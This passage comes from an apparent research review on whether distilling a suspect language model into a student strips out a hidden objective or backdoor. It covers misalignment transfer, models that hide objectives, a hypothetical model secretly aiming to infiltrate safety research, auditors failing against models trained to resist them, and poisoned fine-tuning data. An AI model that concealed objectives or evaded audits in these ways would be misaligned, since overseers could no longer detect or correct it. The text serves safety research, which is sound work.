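| $\tau$ for Qwen2.5 | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The Llama students hardly changed until the teacher's safety training had almost completely failed, while the Qwen students changed gradually. Konig and colleagues suggest that the student's own safety training resists the signal, and that Llama-2's is stronger. If so, a randomly initialized student would be more exposed in one respect, because it has no safety training to resist the signal. The figures are rough because there were only 100 test requests. The researchers also didn't steer the teacher in a random direction as a control, so some of the effect may come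 from steering disrupting the teacher's text. At the highest steering strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers to the harmful requests were degenerate.

Neither study used a teacher that concealed anything. Askin and colleagues' teachers misbehaved openly in most tests, and Konig and colleagues' steering was active while the teacher wrote the training data. A teacher that hides its objective and behaves perfectly on the transfer set might leave a much weaker signal, or none.

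A teacher's reasoning gives the student more information about the teacher than its answers alone. According to Anthropic's summary of Cloud and colleagues' work, a student became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning, even though the researchers had kept only correct answers and aligned reasoning. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) studied something closer to an objective, using a Qwen teacher that favoured gambles and sometimes invented justifications for them. Students trained on its reasoning and answers picked up the habit, including students built on Gemma and Llama. A Qwen student learned to rationalize breaking a rule even from dilemmas in which either choice was allowed. The written reasoning may have shown the preference openly, so the signal need not have been subliminal. But a filter that looks for broken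 rules would have found none in those dilemmas.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found no transfer of censorship when they trained American base models on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched controls, but the students were no more censored after training than before. The study was done by a company on its own product. Also, a model trained on its own answers reached the same financial score, so the students may have learned little from DeepSeek. Still, the result agrees with Askin and colleagues' finding that mathematics problems pass on less misalignment than broad questions.

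If training on narrow data keeps the student from inheriting a hidden objective, a developer has to trade safety against ability. A financial model can be trained on financial questions alone, but a replacement for a general assistant needs data on everything the assistant does, which is the data most likely to pass on the assistant's traits.

### Removing what an objective would need

Lee and Greenblatt both describe a less ambitious use of distillation, limiting what the student knows. Lee imagines a model that secretly aims to infiltrate safety research. If it didn't know where researchers hold their discussions or what their tests look like, it could do less damage, and it might have to work out the missing facts in reasoning that people can read. Greenblatt suggests a student with very little explicit knowledge of AI. Removing that knowledge from the original training data might make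 a model much less capable, but a capable teacher can generate data that avoids the subject.

The unlearning experiments tested the removal of skills and knowledge, so they support using distillation for that purpose more directly than for removing objectives. However, a capable student can work out the removed knowledge again. It might infer facts about AI from the way its teacher approaches problems, and a scheming teacher could encode those facts in its answers. Developers would also have to predict which knowledge the student will never need.

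### Testing the teacher through its student

In Redwood Research's *The distillation double bind*, Westover and colleagues (2026) argue that developers benefit from distilling a suspect model even if they can't tell in advance whether its misalignment will transfer. If it does, the student may be easier to incriminate than the teacher. If it doesn't, the student may be a capable and harmless replacement.

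In the SCAR and "mango" experiments, the students showed the planted behaviour more openly than their teachers did. But the French backdoor was as well hidden in the students as in the teacher. If the same happened with a hidden objective, the developers would have a misaligned model that they believe is harmless.

A reader of the argument asked whether an aligned teacher might accidentally produce a misaligned student, and the reply on Redwood Research's page was that this seems unlikely. But even a small chance can greatly affect what developers should conclude from a student that looks misaligned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of suspect models are misaligned, that a misaligned teacher's student looks misaligned 60% of the time, and that an aligned teacher's student does so 2% of the time. If the student looks misaligned, the probability that its teacher is misaligned rises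 from 10% to 77%. If the student looks fine, it falls to about 4%. If the developers train ten students and treat a single misaligned-looking one as proof that the teacher is misaligned, an aligned teacher fails the test 18% of the time (assuming independent runs), and a teacher that fails has only a 38% chance of being misaligned.

In replies to comments, SebastianP, a co-author, agrees that doing many runs would worsen the problem of false alarms, and proposes comparing the results with students distilled from trusted teachers. He expects the method to work best for blatant misalignment, such as a student that advocates killing all of humanity, because ordinary training rarely produces that by accident, while milder faults would be much weaker evidence.

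He also concedes that transfer between different base models is hard to achieve. His team tried to strengthen it by presenting the training conversations as misaligned, but this failed. The choice of student therefore depends on its purpose, because a student that shares the teacher's base model is more likely to reveal the teacher's hidden objective, while one with unrelated weights is more likely to be a safe replacement.

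Even a clear result might not change what a company does. SebastianP thinks laypeople could follow the basic idea that if a model became evil by learning to imitate another, the other was probably hiding something. But he is sceptical that this would convince the leaders of an AI company, and subliminal learning complicates the explanation. A commenter adds that companies have taken months or years to fix known alignment problems, and have left some unfixed. SebastianP replies that the evidence could still lead safety researchers to stop trusting the suspect model's research and to look harder for direct proof.

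### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to distil a model with a known hidden objective into a randomly initialized student and then look for the objective in the student. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model of the kind that could serve as the teacher. They gave it a concealed objective to test alignment audits, which examine the motives behind a model's behaviour as well as the behaviour. No published experiment seems to have run this distillation test, although one may exist in little-known work.

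A convincing experiment would distil the same teacher into students with each of the four initializations, then repeat this with a control teacher trained the same way but without the hidden objective. Auditors would then examine all the students without knowing which was which. The freshly initialized students could be small, since the comparison matters more than their ability, but they would need to be capable enough to pursue an objective.

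The audit is likely to be the weakest part. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) cite a benchmark on which the automated auditors that companies use largely failed against models trained to resist them. Rosu and Wang trained a small auditor to match a much larger one, with few false alarms. Inspecting the distillation data can't replace the audit, because Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean ones.

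The table's entries are expectations based on evidence about backdoors, skills and visible traits. No one has yet tested them directly on a hidden objective.

| Student | Likely to remove | May remain | Cost for a language model | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Anything in the old weights that does not affect the teacher's answers | Biases in the teacher's answers, and any objective that training itself recreates | Highest, possibly close to pretraining | Audit it alongside a fresh student of a trusted teacher |
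| Compromised-start | Visible misbehaviour, if the teacher is trustworthy | Much of the structure behind the objective | Lowest | Relearning test, and unrelated fine-tuning to see whether the behaviour returns |
| Partly re-initialized | More of the old structure as the damage increases | Structure in the surviving weights, and biases in the teacher's answers | In between; 60–80% of retraining for UNDO's strongest setting | Relearning tests at several levels of damage |
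| Shared-base | An objective that arose after the base model, if the teacher's answers do not pass it on | Traits that transfer more easily between related models, and any fault in the base model | Low compared with the original reinforcement learning | Compare it with a student of a trusted teacher from the same base, then repeat with an unrelated base |
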